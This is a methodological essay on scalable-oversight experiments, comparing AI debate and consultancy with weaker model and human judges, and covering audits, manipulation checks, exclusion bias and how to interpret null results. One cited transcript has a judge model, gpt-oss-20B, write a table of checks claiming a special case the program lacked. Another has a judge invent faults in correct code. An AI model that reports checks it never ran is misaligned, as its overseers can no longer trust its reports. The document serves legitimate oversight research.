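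The speeches did change the judges' verdicts. On programming tasks with two solutions from GPT-5-mini, the judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions without speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts given without speeches, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Elasky and Nakasako concluded that the judges were too credulous. Two confident debaters answering each other's objections seemed to convince the judge that at least one must be right, even when both were wrong.

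Three months later, the researchers blamed the benchmark instead. Their AI reviewers found at least one problem in 57% of the 1,140 original programming tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, but the automatic test expected nine. Both debaters wrote solutions that gave ten, and the judge accepted them. The test marked the solutions as wrong, so the score counted the judge's correct decision as a mistake.

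Faulty tests probably aren't the whole explanation. Consultancy judges on the same benchmark accepted far fewer solutions that the tests marked as wrong, so faulty tests can explain the difference only if debate made judges more likely to accept correct solutions that the tests had wrongly marked as incorrect. Debate also did significantly worse in six of the eight comparisons with two proposed solutions. At least two of those six must have been on ARC-AGI, where a solution is right only if it matches the correct grid.

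An experimenter should check the answer key before concluding that judges misused the arguments, starting with the questions where judges agree with each other and disagree with the key. Mathematics problems can create a similar difficulty when only the final answer is scored. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found correct answers that rested on unsound reasoning. A judge who uses the debate well, spots the unsound step and rejects the solution gets a worse score.

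### Five pairings and two outcomes

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's follow-up used a simpler protocol and different tasks. One model proposed a solution, and another copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution with no critic. The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the earlier set.

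Most of the proposed solutions were correct, which makes accuracy misleading. Suppose 75 solutions out of 100 are correct. One judge accepts all 100, while another accepts 60 of the 75 correct ones and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Both are right 75% of the time, but only the second can tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. It starts with an F1 score for each kind:

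F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For wrong solutions, a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct one that the judge rejects, and a miss is a wrong one that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. The judge who accepts everything has an F1 of 86% for correct solutions and 0% for wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 43%. The second judge has F1 scores of 83% and 55%, which give a macro-F1 of 69%.

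The results fell into two groups:

| Debater and judge | Problems solved alone: debater, judge | Solutions misclassified: critic, judge without speeches | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge's own checking: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74%, 65% | 11%, 22% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 63%, 13% | 9%, 24% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
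| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 (logic) | 61%, 29% | 22%, 37% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68%, 59% | 20%, 17% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65%, 52% | 24%, 25% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The two null results, in the last two rows, are fairly precise, because their confidence intervals rule out gains of more than about 4 points.

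Gains in macro-F1 aren't comparable with the accuracy gains that most debate studies report. In the first pairing, the 14-point gain in macro-F1 corresponds to a fall in wrong verdicts from 19.5% to 12.1%. In all three successful pairings, most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Reducing this error matters in training because accepting a wrong solution rewards a model for bad work.

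In every pairing, the debater solved more problems than the judge, but the size of that lead doesn't explain the results. Qwen3-4B was 13 points behind its debater and gained nothing, while Qwen3.5-35B was 9 points behind and gained a lot. The gap between how accurately the critic and the judge classify solutions fits the results much better. In the three successful pairings, the critic made far fewer mistakes than the judge made when shown only the solution. In the other two, the critic made about as many or slightly more.

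The last column gives the verification rate, which is how often the judge did its own work before reaching a correct verdict, for example by tracing the code, deriving the rule from the examples or constructing a counterexample. In the three successful pairings, the rate was between 78% and 100% in every condition. For gpt-oss-20B, it fell sharply when a critic took part and was lowest, at 16%, when the critic gave only an opening speech.

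Two transcripts show what the rate is meant to capture. One programming task was to construct a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposed solution allowed totals as small as *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge, working alone, repeated the examples supplied with the task and accepted the solution. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the solution.

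In the other transcript, the critic correctly warned the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote in a table of checks that the program had a special rule for zero, though it had none, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The second judge's table looked like careful checking, so counting tables or worked steps wouldn't be enough. Someone has to confirm that the steps are correct, for example by running the program on the same input.

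The verification rates are less certain than the accuracy results. A single AI reviewer, a version of Claude Opus, labelled the transcripts, and no person checked a sample. One of the judges, also a version of Claude Opus, received the highest rates. Each code-pairing figure comes from 51 to 89 transcripts, so its margin of error is roughly 10 to 13 points. The drop from 82% to 31% is too large to be due to chance, but the labels would be much easier to trust if a person checked a few dozen transcripts.

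### How the judge's instructions changed the benefit

The researchers then reran the verdicts in the first pairing without changing what the debaters had written. They tried a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, and shorter instructions for both judges. Debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 was:

| Judge | Original instructions | Shorter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 7.3 points |
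| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 points | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Scores after debate stayed between 83% and 85% in all four cases, while consultancy scores rose from 69% to as much as 82%. The stronger judge needed the critic less, which supports the idea that the gap between critic and judge matters. This is better evidence than the comparison of five pairings, because the researchers changed the judge and kept the transcripts the same.

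The instructions had a more worrying effect. The original version told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own test of the solution, which led Qwen3.5-35B to reject many correct solutions in consultancy. Half of debate's apparent benefit came from comparing it with this unusually weak consultancy baseline. Telling judges to check independently seems to have encouraged them to invent faults. In one debate, the judge rejected a correct program for a bug that the line just above had ruled out, although the proposer and the critic both thought the program was right.

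Shorter instructions weren't better for every model. They lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every condition, partly because of the unreadable verdicts. The researchers didn't rerun the two logic pairings, so those gains might shrink as well. An experimenter can guard against this by writing at least two sets of instructions, running every condition with each, and comparing debate with the best baseline from any set.

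### An audit before using debate

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's shorter account of the study, recommends an audit before using debate on a new kind of task. The experimenter first confirms, on a small set of problems with known answers, that the critic classifies proposed solutions better than the judge does. The experimenter then runs some short debates and reads the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims or only summarises them. If either test fails, more rounds of argument are unlikely to help.

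The set can't be too small. Suppose the critic misclassifies 11% of solutions and the judge 22%, as in the first pairing. With 100 solutions, the margin of error on that 11-point gap is about 10 points, so the audit would only just detect it, even though a gap of that size had a large effect on the results. A few hundred solutions would be safer.

The audit is a sensible precaution but not a proven predictor. The researchers found the pattern in the same five pairings that it explains, and they call it a hypothesis. The three successful pairings also contained the most capable models, so general ability might explain the split. Every critic came from the same model family as its judge and might have shared some of its blind spots. Testing the rule properly would mean running the audit on new pairings, predicting which judges will benefit, and only then running the full debates.

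The audit also needs problems with known answers. A developer who lacks answers to the hardest problems can audit debate on easier problems of the same kind, but the critic's advantage over the judge may differ on the hardest ones.

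## Placing and analysing checks without biasing the experiment

An audit like this one happens before the main experiment, so it can't affect the verdicts that the experimenter later analyses, but a check inside the experiment can. Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether judges noticed the line about the spare pumps, and just before the verdict asks them what the engineer ordered the night before she sailed. A judge who had skimmed past the line now knows that it matters, and may change sides because of the question.

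### Where to put a check

| Place | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| In a pilot | Leaves the main verdicts alone, and leaves time to fix a problem | The judges or experts in the main experiment may behave differently |
| In a separate sample, run alongside | Leaves the main verdicts alone, and uses the same materials in the same weeks | Needs extra judges, and gives no information about individual judges in the main sample |
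| Before the verdict | Measures what the judge knows or thinks when it matters | May change the verdict |
| After the verdict | Can't change that verdict | The judge may have forgotten, or may answer in a way that fits the verdict |

Hauser and colleagues argue that researchers are wrong to treat checks as neutral measurements, because answering a question can change what a participant thinks next. In one experiment they describe, making people feel sorrow lowered their satisfaction with life in general, but not if the experimenters first asked them how they felt. In another line of research, the difficulty of recalling something affected people's later judgments only if they had first rated that difficulty.

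Attention checks can also change how people behave later in the experiment. One common kind hides an instruction in a long paragraph, telling the reader to ignore the question that follows and click somewhere else. People who had passed such a check spent longer on a later reasoning test, and answered more reflectively, than people who took the test first. A quiz on the rules of debate probably has a similar effect, since a judge who has just answered a question about dishonest experts will be on guard against them. The experimenter may want this, but then every condition needs the same quiz, and the results apply to judges who have been warned.

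Asking after the verdict also has problems. A judge who has just ruled that the engineer knew about the leak may infer that the evidence was clear. A judge who passes a check at the end may also have skimmed the decisive speech, because attention varies during a session. In a survey with four attention checks, passing one correlated with passing another at only 0.38 to 0.46. Hauser and colleagues would often prefer to run the check in a pilot, with similar people and shortly before the main study.

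For simple factual questions, it may matter less whether the check comes before or after the outcome measure. Kane and Barabas (2018), in *No Harm in Checking*, repeated several published experiments and asked participants about the content of the treatment either just before or just after measuring the outcome. They found little evidence that asking first distorted the results, and no evidence that asking afterwards made people worse at answering. They recommend asking immediately afterwards, which has little downside and removes the risk of distortion. In an oversight experiment, that means asking after the judge gives a verdict but before the judge learns the correct answer.

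However, most judges decide many questions, so a check given after one verdict could influence the next. The experimenter can save checks for each judge's last session or give them to a random subset of judges.

### Should every experiment include a check?

Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, reply to Hauser and colleagues. They agree that an obvious check can interfere with an experiment, but they don't accept that leaving it out is better, because an experiment tests a hypothesis only if the treatment changed what it was supposed to change. In their view, "one always should and always can find a way to implement one". They also want checks to measure unintended changes. If an experimenter gives the honest debater the decisive line, for example, a good check would measure whether the line reached the judge and whether the debater's speeches became longer or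 more confident.

Fayant, Sigall and colleagues are more sceptical of checks than Hauser and colleagues. In *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, they argue that checks used outside pilot studies rarely provide information about whether a manipulation changed what it was meant to change and not something else.

The direct way to find out whether a check interferes is to run both conditions with and without it, which makes four groups. This takes many judges. Even with 100 in each group and accuracy around 70%, the margin of error on the change in the protocol's benefit is about 18 points. A similar test in psychology failed to settle a dispute. Researchers had reported that people find cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile. A large replication didn't find the effect, but it had added a manipulation check and pointed a camera at the participants.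 A later experiment found the effect only without the camera, but the difference between the results with and without it wasn't significant.

Oversight experiments can avoid much of this dispute because many of their checks don't require asking participants questions. Counting quotations in a transcript after the session, for example, can't change the verdict. With a model judge, the experimenter can also score its written reasoning afterwards, as Elasky and colleagues did, or copy the conversation just before the verdict and ask the copy the check question. (Telling a judge to write out its reasoning may change its verdicts, so that instruction should be the same in every condition.) Hauser and colleagues' objection therefore matters mainly for human judges, whose understanding is hard to measure without asking them questions.

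Scoring transcripts creates a different problem, because the scorer may be wrong. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, a simulation study, recommends using measures of known reliability. For a transcript scorer, this means having people label a sample without knowing the condition or the verdict, then reporting how many real cases the scorer missed and how many it wrongly flagged. The oracle control also tests the scorer. If the scorer finds the decisive passage no more often when the experimenter has given it to the honest debater, either the debaters aren't quoting it or the scorer is faulty, and reading a few transcripts will show which. Kane (2024), in *More than meets the ITT*, likewise warns that a failed check may reflect a bad measure rather than a failed treatment.

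### Why dropping judges who fail can create a false gain

Kane reports that studies of online surveys often find 15% to 40% of respondents inattentive. Dropping these people to clean up the data can undo the random assignment that made the groups comparable.

Suppose half of the judges are careful and score 85%, half are careless and score 65%, and debate doesn't affect either score. Random assignment puts the same mixture in both groups, so each group averages 75%. The experimenter then asks the debate judges a question about the debate and drops everyone who gets it wrong. The other judges saw no debate, so they aren't asked, and none are dropped. If only the careful judges pass, the experiment shows 85% with debate and 75% without it, a 10-point gain that comes entirely from dropping the careless debate judges.

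Giving both groups a check may not solve this. Suppose the comparison condition is consultancy, and its check, a question about one expert's speech, is easy enough for half of the careless judges to pass. The remaining consultancy judges score about 78%, which leaves a false gain of about 7 points.

Dropping judges can also hide a real benefit. Suppose debate holds judges' attention and makes half of the inattentive ones attentive, raising accuracy from 75% to 80%. If the experimenter keeps only the attentive judges, both groups score 85% and the experiment shows no benefit.

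Excluding participants who fail a check can bias the experiment even when failure rates are equal across conditions, because different kinds of people may fail in each condition. In a survey experiment about nuclear weapons, 6.4% of participants failed the check in one condition and 7.5% in another, but women made up about 25% of those who failed in the first condition and 64% in the second.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn against this class of mistakes, in which researchers sort or adjust data by something the treatment may have changed. Researchers can easily make such a mistake without noticing. For example, Recchia and colleagues replaced participants who averaged under two minutes per question. Participants who also had two arguments to read would meet that minimum more easily, so the rule may have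 removed fewer careless people from the group with arguments.

Evidence from published surveys suggests that the damage is often small. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* (Lundmark, 2025) compared treatment effects among people who passed and failed various checks. In 23 comparisons the effect was significantly larger among those who passed, in 2 it was significantly smaller, and in 41 the difference was not significant. Dropping the people who failed did not change the experiments' main conclusions. On average, those people still responded to the treatments, so they must have been paying some attention.

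This somewhat reassures researchers who have already dropped participants, but it also means they gained little by doing so. Manipulation checks increased the measured effects more than other checks did. Lundmark sees this as an advantage, but manipulation checks normally come after the treatment, so some of the increase could be due to the bias in the example above.

It is much safer to test judges' attention and reading, and exclude those who fail, before they see any part of the protocol. The result then applies only to judges who can pass, but the groups remain comparable. If the experimenter has to exclude people later, *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* recommends adjusting for anything that affects both attention and the outcome. Reading ability would be an obvious candidate in a debate experiment. The adjustment works only for causes that the experimenter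 measured.

Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study limited the problem by rotating each judge through all three conditions, so removing a careless judge removed the same person from every condition. Some bias could remain, because judges who trusted irrelevant arguments were more likely to fail the catch trials. But removing those judges would have made arguments look more helpful, so this bias can't explain why the study found no benefit from them.

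### Estimating the effect on judges who followed the protocol

The main analysis should keep every judge in the condition they were randomly assigned to, including those who failed a check. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It measures the effect of giving people the protocol, whether or not they read it carefully and understand it. *Don't Drop Noncompliers*, a 2026 conference session, describes a case where dropping people who hadn't followed instructions produced significant results that disappeared when the researchers kept everyone.

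Sometimes the experimenter also wants to know how much the protocol helped those who followed it. Suppose each judge in the debate group gets a link to a transcript, but only 40% of them open it. Nobody in the other group can see one. The debate group scores 64% and the other group 60%. If the link does nothing for people who don't open it, the whole 4-point difference comes from the 40% who did, and the average benefit to them is

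4 points / 0.4 = 10 points.

When some judges in the comparison group also read the transcript, the experimenter divides by the difference between the two groups' reading rates. If 50% read it in the debate group and 10% in the comparison group, the divisor is still 0.4.

Dividing the overall effect uses only the difference that chance created, so it avoids comparing judges who opened the transcript with those who didn't. Judges who open transcripts are probably more careful and would have scored higher anyway. The method belongs to a family called instrumental variables, which Imbens (2014) reviews from an economist's perspective in *Instrumental Variables*.

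Dividing doesn't make the evidence stronger, because the margin of error grows by the same factor as the estimate. With 100 judgments per condition, an estimate of 4 points give or take 13 becomes 10 points give or take about 33. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* applies the method to a replication of research on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. The manipulation had only partly worked, and critics had blamed this for the null result, but the result was still null after adjustment.

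The calculation also depends on assumptions that an oversight experiment can easily break:

| Assumption | How an oversight experiment can break it |
|---|---|
| Chance alone decides who gets the protocol | Researchers pick the more thoughtful judges for debate, as Rahman and colleagues did |
| The protocol affects accuracy only through the step that the check measures | A debate misleads judges who miss the decisive evidence |
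| The protocol doesn't make any judge less likely to take that step | Some judges stop checking claims themselves once a critic takes part |
| One judge's condition doesn't affect another judge's verdicts | Judges share ways to expose a dishonest expert, as they did in Michael and colleagues' experiment |
| The check measures the step correctly | An automatic scorer misses many of the cases |

The estimate can be far off when these assumptions fail. Suppose the 40% are judges who used the decisive evidence and gained 10 points of accuracy from it, while the other 60% heard an unanswered misleading argument and lost 5 points. The overall effect is 4 − 3 = 1 point, and dividing by 0.4 gives 2.5 points instead of 10. Or suppose that nobody was misled, but the scorer found only half of the cases where judges used the evidence. The experimenter then divides 4 by 0.2 and reports a 20-point benefit,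 twice the true one.

An early, simple step such as opening the transcript is therefore a better basis for the calculation than a late one such as using the evidence. A judge who never opens the transcript is unlikely to be affected by it, but one who reads it and misses the key line may still change their opinion.

Even the undivided 4 points may overstate the effect of the evidence if judges were also responding to the debaters' confidence.

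### Leaving out a whole condition

When a check fails throughout a condition, researchers may want to exclude that condition. This doesn't disturb random assignment among the others, but it lets researchers discard results they don't like, because they tend to look hardest for faults where the results are disappointing. They can prevent this by writing the exclusion rule before the experiment or by publishing the analysis both with and without the condition.

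In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) excluded part of their data from one analysis in this way. In their protocol, two experts who disagree look for the source of their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge then gives the verdict. Accuracy averaged 62.1% with this protocol and 49.2% with debate across two pairs of expert models, three sets of difficult questions and two judges.

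The researchers then asked whether weaker judges benefited more from the new protocol. They added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges on each set of questions by their unaided scores. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, the new protocol beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points for the others. The researchers excluded the other pair of experts, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, from this analysis because it "showed no significant variation in judge ability".

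The published scores for that pair support the statement, at least for the two judges they cover. In each cell below, GPT-4o-mini comes first and Gemma-3-4B second:

| Questions | Judge alone | Judge with double consultancy | Gain over debate from the new protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 22.8%, 22.8% | 66.7%, 45.2% | 8.0, 27.5 points |
| SuperGPQA | 18.1%, 18.1% | 52.8%, 56.9% | 24.5, 20.5 points |
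| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.5%, 20.0% | 51.2%, 55.0% | 26.2, 21.2 points |

The reason for the exclusion makes sense, because judges who don't differ in ability can't show how ability affects the benefit. The exclusion also doesn't look like an attempt to hide bad results, because the excluded pair stayed in the main comparison. Its average gain there was 21.3 points, against 4.3 for the pair that the researchers kept in the ability analysis.

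But the same two judges hardly differed on the kept pair's questions either. Their largest gap was 9.1 points, with a margin of error of about 11. On GPQA, two questions out of 126 determined which judge ranked as weaker, and the two judges gained 3.6 and 15.9 points from the new protocol. GPT-4 may have supplied the missing variation, but Jiang and colleagues list an unaided GPT-4 run only on the kept pair's questions. The other pair might have passed the same test with an unaided GPT-4 run on its questions.

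Unaided accuracy also seems to be the wrong measure of ability. GPQA questions have four options, so both judges did no better than guessing without help. But when they read independent arguments from both experts, one scored 66.7% and the other 45.2%. They differed in how well they could judge arguments, which is the ability that matters in this experiment.

The researchers could have kept the pair if they had ranked the judges by their double-consultancy scores, and this ranking would have supported their conclusion. On all three sets of questions, the judge that did worse with double consultancy gained more from the new protocol. This is only suggestive, because on two of the sets the judges were about 4 points apart, with at most 80 questions in each set.

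In the same experiment, Jiang and colleagues also excluded unfinished sessions when calculating accuracy. This exclusion is smaller and easier to assess. In one configuration, 6 of 72 debates failed to finish, compared with 1 of 72 sessions of the new protocol. If debates on harder questions were more likely to fail, leaving them out would distort the comparison. The new protocol's advantage falls from 24.5 points to about 19 in the worst case, which counts all six missing debates as correct verdicts and the new protocol's one missing session as a wrong one. The missing sessions therefore can't account for most of the advantage.

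## Deciding what a null result shows once the checks are in

Suppose an experimenter has run the checks without disturbing the experiment, and debate still shows no benefit. The experimenter then has to decide how much of the null result to attribute to debate and how much to the set-up. Reading the checks in a fixed order helps, because an early failure makes the later ones uninformative. For example, if the experts knew no more than the judges, it hardly matters how well they argued.

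### From pattern to verdict

Each verdict below assumes that the checks in the rows above it have passed.

| What the checks show | What the null result shows |
|---|---|
| The experts know no more than the judges, or the floor and ceiling lie close together | Nothing about the protocol, which the experiment didn't test |
| The experts know more but argue badly | These experts can't make the protocol work, though better ones might |
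| The honest side loses even with the answer and the reasons for it | Something is probably wrong with the judge, the format or the task |
| The honest side wins with that help but not without it | Possibly a fault in the protocol, which needs honest debaters to find good arguments themselves |
| Every check passes, but the margin of error is wide | Very little, until the experimenter collects more data |
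| Every check passes, and the margin of error rules out a worthwhile benefit | The protocol doesn't help in this setting |

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-4 debaters knew more than their judges but argued badly. In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit, the critic classified solutions no better than the judge did, so these pairings had no useful gap in ability to test.

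When the honest side loses even with help, giving the decisive evidence directly to the judge shows whether the debate is failing to convey that evidence, perhaps because of a tight word limit.

Showing the same debates to another kind of judge also helps interpret a null result. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment improved by 16 points, so the debates evidently contained something a judge could use. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance. The average change for these two models is close to zero, which would look like a null result for debate even though the two judges may have responded in opposite ways.

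The hardest result to interpret is one where the honest side wins with help and loses without it. Debate is of little use if honest debaters can't find the decisive evidence themselves, but the experimenter needs to try better debaters before concluding that the protocol is at fault.

If every check passes, honest debaters usually win, so judges must be scoring well after debates. A null result then means they score about as well in the comparison condition.

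*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes an experiment that comes close to this. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only 4 of the 36 squares in a picture. On handwritten digits, it scored 60.6% with random squares and 99.2% when a program picked the most helpful ones, as high as a classifier that saw whole pictures. One agent chose all four squares in consultancy, while two opposing agents shared the choice in debate. The researchers trained a separate judge for each protocol. When the judges saw only the squares, they scored 95.8% after consultancy and 92.3% after the best version of debate.

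The researchers also trained a judge that couldn't tell which agent had chosen which square, and it was only 87.0% accurate in debate. The original debate judge was therefore using the debate's structure, but debate still had no advantage. However, debate could have improved on consultancy by at most 3.4 points on the digits. Experimenters should measure how much accuracy could improve over the comparison condition, as well as over the floor.

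### How far a null result should lower confidence

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the checks matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that debate works for a certain kind of judge and question. If debate works and the set-up is sound, the experiment still has a 20% chance of a null result through bad luck. The chance of a null result rises to 95% if debate doesn't work or the set-up is faulty.

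Before seeing any checks, this person thinks the set-up is 60% likely to be sound. If debate works, the chance of a null result is

0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.50.

If debate doesn't work, the chance is 0.95 whatever the set-up. After a null result, the probability that debate works is therefore

(0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.34.

The checks change the first number in the calculation:

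| | Chance that the set-up is sound | Chance of a null result if debate works | Confidence in debate after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks failed | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| No checks | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Checks passed | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

A null result should hardly change anyone's mind if the checks failed. If they passed, it lowers confidence in the hypothesized effect by about twice as much as it would without any checks.

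Passing the checks doesn't make up for a small sample. If a sound experiment has only a 50% chance of detecting a real benefit, a null result with passed checks lowers confidence in a benefit to about 0.35, as a null result from the larger experiment did without any checks.

Repeating an unchecked experiment doesn't replace the checks. If two unrelated set-ups are each 60% likely to be sound, null results from both lower confidence to 0.22. If the second experiment reuses the first one's questions, prompts and judges, the set-ups are either both sound or both faulty, and confidence falls only to 0.30.

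### When judges ignore good arguments

The calculation assumes that people agree on what counts as a faulty set-up. They may disagree if the honest debaters produce the decisive evidence and the judges disregard it. Someone who calls this a fault in the set-up will stay near 0.48, while someone who thinks a protocol has to work with judges like these will consider the set-up sound and go down to 0.20.

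The case for blaming the set-up is that the theory of debate assumes a judge who is limited only by computing power and has no biases that a debater can exploit. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* argues that experimenters should train their judges, because otherwise they can't tell whether debate works for the reason the theory gives. Michael and colleagues also thought that training judges better would raise accuracy in their debates.

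The argument for blaming the protocol for a null result is that nobody will have ideal judges. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats judge training as part of the protocol's design, along with the use of counterarguments and the choice of when to consult a human. The claim to test is then that the whole scheme is safe with real people, even when they are systematically wrong. The image researchers concede that developers can train real judges only to a limited extent. Training may also not help with some questions, since Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the best arguments on both sides could be too complex for the judge to understand.

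Some evidence suggests that the protocol can make up for weak judges, at least when they are human. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the methods they tried for combining model judges significantly improved accuracy.

Better judges don't always strengthen the case for debate. In the image experiment, debate beat consultancy by 5 to 23 points when the judge had learned only from random squares, because a consultant could mislead that judge by choosing squares selectively. Debate limited this but did little better than averaging the judge's verdicts over many random selections of squares. After the researchers trained judges for each protocol, debate no longer had a clear advantage.

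Experimenters can avoid much of this dispute by stating their claim precisely before they start. "Debate helps judges who check what they read" is a different claim from "debate helps online volunteers after ten minutes of instruction". If volunteers ignore good evidence, the null result is strong evidence against the claim about volunteers but hardly any evidence against the claim about careful judges. A developer choosing a protocol mostly needs to know how well it works with the judges the developer will use. Researchers who blame the judges for a null result should also run a follow-up with better ones, because otherwise no result could count against the protocol.

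### Can checks become an excuse?

A researcher who hopes that debate works can find some fault in almost any experiment that suggests otherwise. In an online discussion of Michael and colleagues' 2023 paper, one reader suspected that the researchers would have presented any result as encouraging. The paper's main result was positive, but the reader thought debate's 10-point advantage was too weak to call promising.

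One of the paper's authors replied that the result was positive, and gave reasons why such an experiment could miss a benefit even if debate is a good method. The experts' only advantage was having read a story that takes about half an hour to read. Each human debate took around two person-hours, which limited the sample size. A persistent judge can also get a lot of information from a consultant, which makes consultancy harder to beat. The author acknowledged having started out as an optimist about debate.

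The accusation of spin was unfair, since some of the same researchers had already published two null results on debate and announced them in the titles. But the reader's worry about excuses is still partly justified. Although the author's reasons are plausible, they came after the result, and nearly all of them suggest that debate is better than it looked. The reply didn't list any reasons why the experiment might have exaggerated the benefit.

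Another author added that two of the researchers had judged 36 human debates without a mistake, and guessed that more careful judges would score at least 90%. Two judges of average accuracy would have had about a 0.2% chance of a perfect record, so these two were probably better than average. But the author chose them after seeing their scores. It would be fairer to define a careful judge in advance and then test whether new judges who fit the definition reach 90%.

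### Fixing the checks in advance

The best protection against excuses is to decide before the experiment which checks to run, what score counts as a pass and what each pattern of results will mean. Some journals enforce this through Registered Reports, which Chambers and Tzavella describe in detail. Researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before collecting data, and reviewers can ask for changes. Once the editors accept the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results fairly.

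AMPPS, a journal of psychological methods, also requires the study to pass the positive controls and manipulation checks specified in the plan. The plan must define floor and ceiling effects, so researchers can't decide afterwards that the scores had no room to rise.

These checks have to be outcome-neutral, meaning they don't depend on the main hypothesis or the main outcome. The judge's accuracy when given the decisive line qualifies, because it is the same whether or not debate works. The share of ordinary debates in which the honest side finds the line is not outcome-neutral, because finding it is part of what debate is supposed to achieve. Researchers who discarded every experiment with a low share would keep mainly those in which debate had succeeded. They should still report the share to help explain the result, but they shouldn't use it to decide whether to accept the result.

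Checks that rely on a statistical test also need an adequate sample, as Chambers and Tzavella point out. Suppose judges with the decisive line must score at least 80% to pass. With 100 judgments, judges whose true accuracy is 90% will almost always pass, and those at 70% will pass only about 2% of the time. With 20 judgments, judges at 70% will pass about 24% of the time.

Chambers and Tzavella also warn against treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no effect. The plan should name the smallest benefit worth having, and the researchers shouldn't conclude that debate doesn't help unless their data rule out a benefit of that size. If judges score about 70% and debate makes no difference, the experiment needs roughly 1,000 judgments per condition to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point benefit.

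Compulsory checks don't seem to suppress null results. In psychology, 56% of Registered Reports failed to confirm their first hypothesis, compared with 4% of ordinary articles. Some of that difference may come from researchers using the format for riskier hypotheses. At the three journals where Chambers edited Registered Reports, none were rejected after data collection.

The main drawback is that the first review usually adds several months, by which time newer models may have replaced the ones in the plan. Researchers can avoid the delay by publishing a dated plan themselves, but then no reviewer will have questioned their pass marks.

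### Checking positive results too

Researchers have less reason to look for faults when they get the result they wanted, but a faulty set-up can produce a false benefit as well as hide a real one. Suppose a sound experiment has an 80% chance of a positive result if debate works and a 5% chance if it doesn't, while a faulty one has a 30% chance either way. A positive result then raises confidence that debate works from 0.50 to 0.93 if the checks passed, 0.80 if there were no checks and 0.56 if the checks failed.

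In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), pairs of model judges debated for up to three rounds which of two responses followed an instruction better. When the researchers paired a very small model with a much stronger one, accuracy rose by about 30 points between the first and final verdicts. Nobody can check this gain, because the software recorded unreadable first verdicts as votes for response A and didn't save the full replies or mark which verdicts were unreadable. If the small model's first verdicts were often unreadable, some of the gain came from faulty record-keeping. The researchers sensibly treat the result as only suggestive.

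Elasky and colleagues' gains held up better when Julian Michael questioned their use of macro-F1. This measure gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are balanced, even if they are guessing. When half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts 50% of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 50%, and one who accepts 90% at random gets about 40%. Debate could therefore have appeared to help just by making judges accept fewer solutions.

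For the code pairing that benefited from debate, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges with the same acceptance rates would have scored. Debate's advantage would have been about 1 point, compared with the measured 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 points.

Their later results on mathematics problems show a different weakness. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, macro-F1 was 68.2% after consultancy and 74.6% after debate, which the researchers count as a success for debate. But the same judge scored 75.0% when it saw only the proposed solution, so debate had only avoided the harm that the consultant's speeches did.

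### A baseline that is too easy to beat

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that ordinary consultancy is too weak a baseline, because beating it mostly shows that judges do better when they always hear both sides.

They also think the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure, because judges can score well by deferring to an expert that is usually right. If judges who defer score 90% in open consultancy and debate judges score 85%, debate looks like a failure, even if its judges would catch far more lies from a dishonest expert. An experiment with this baseline could pass every check and still produce a null result that doesn't count against debate.

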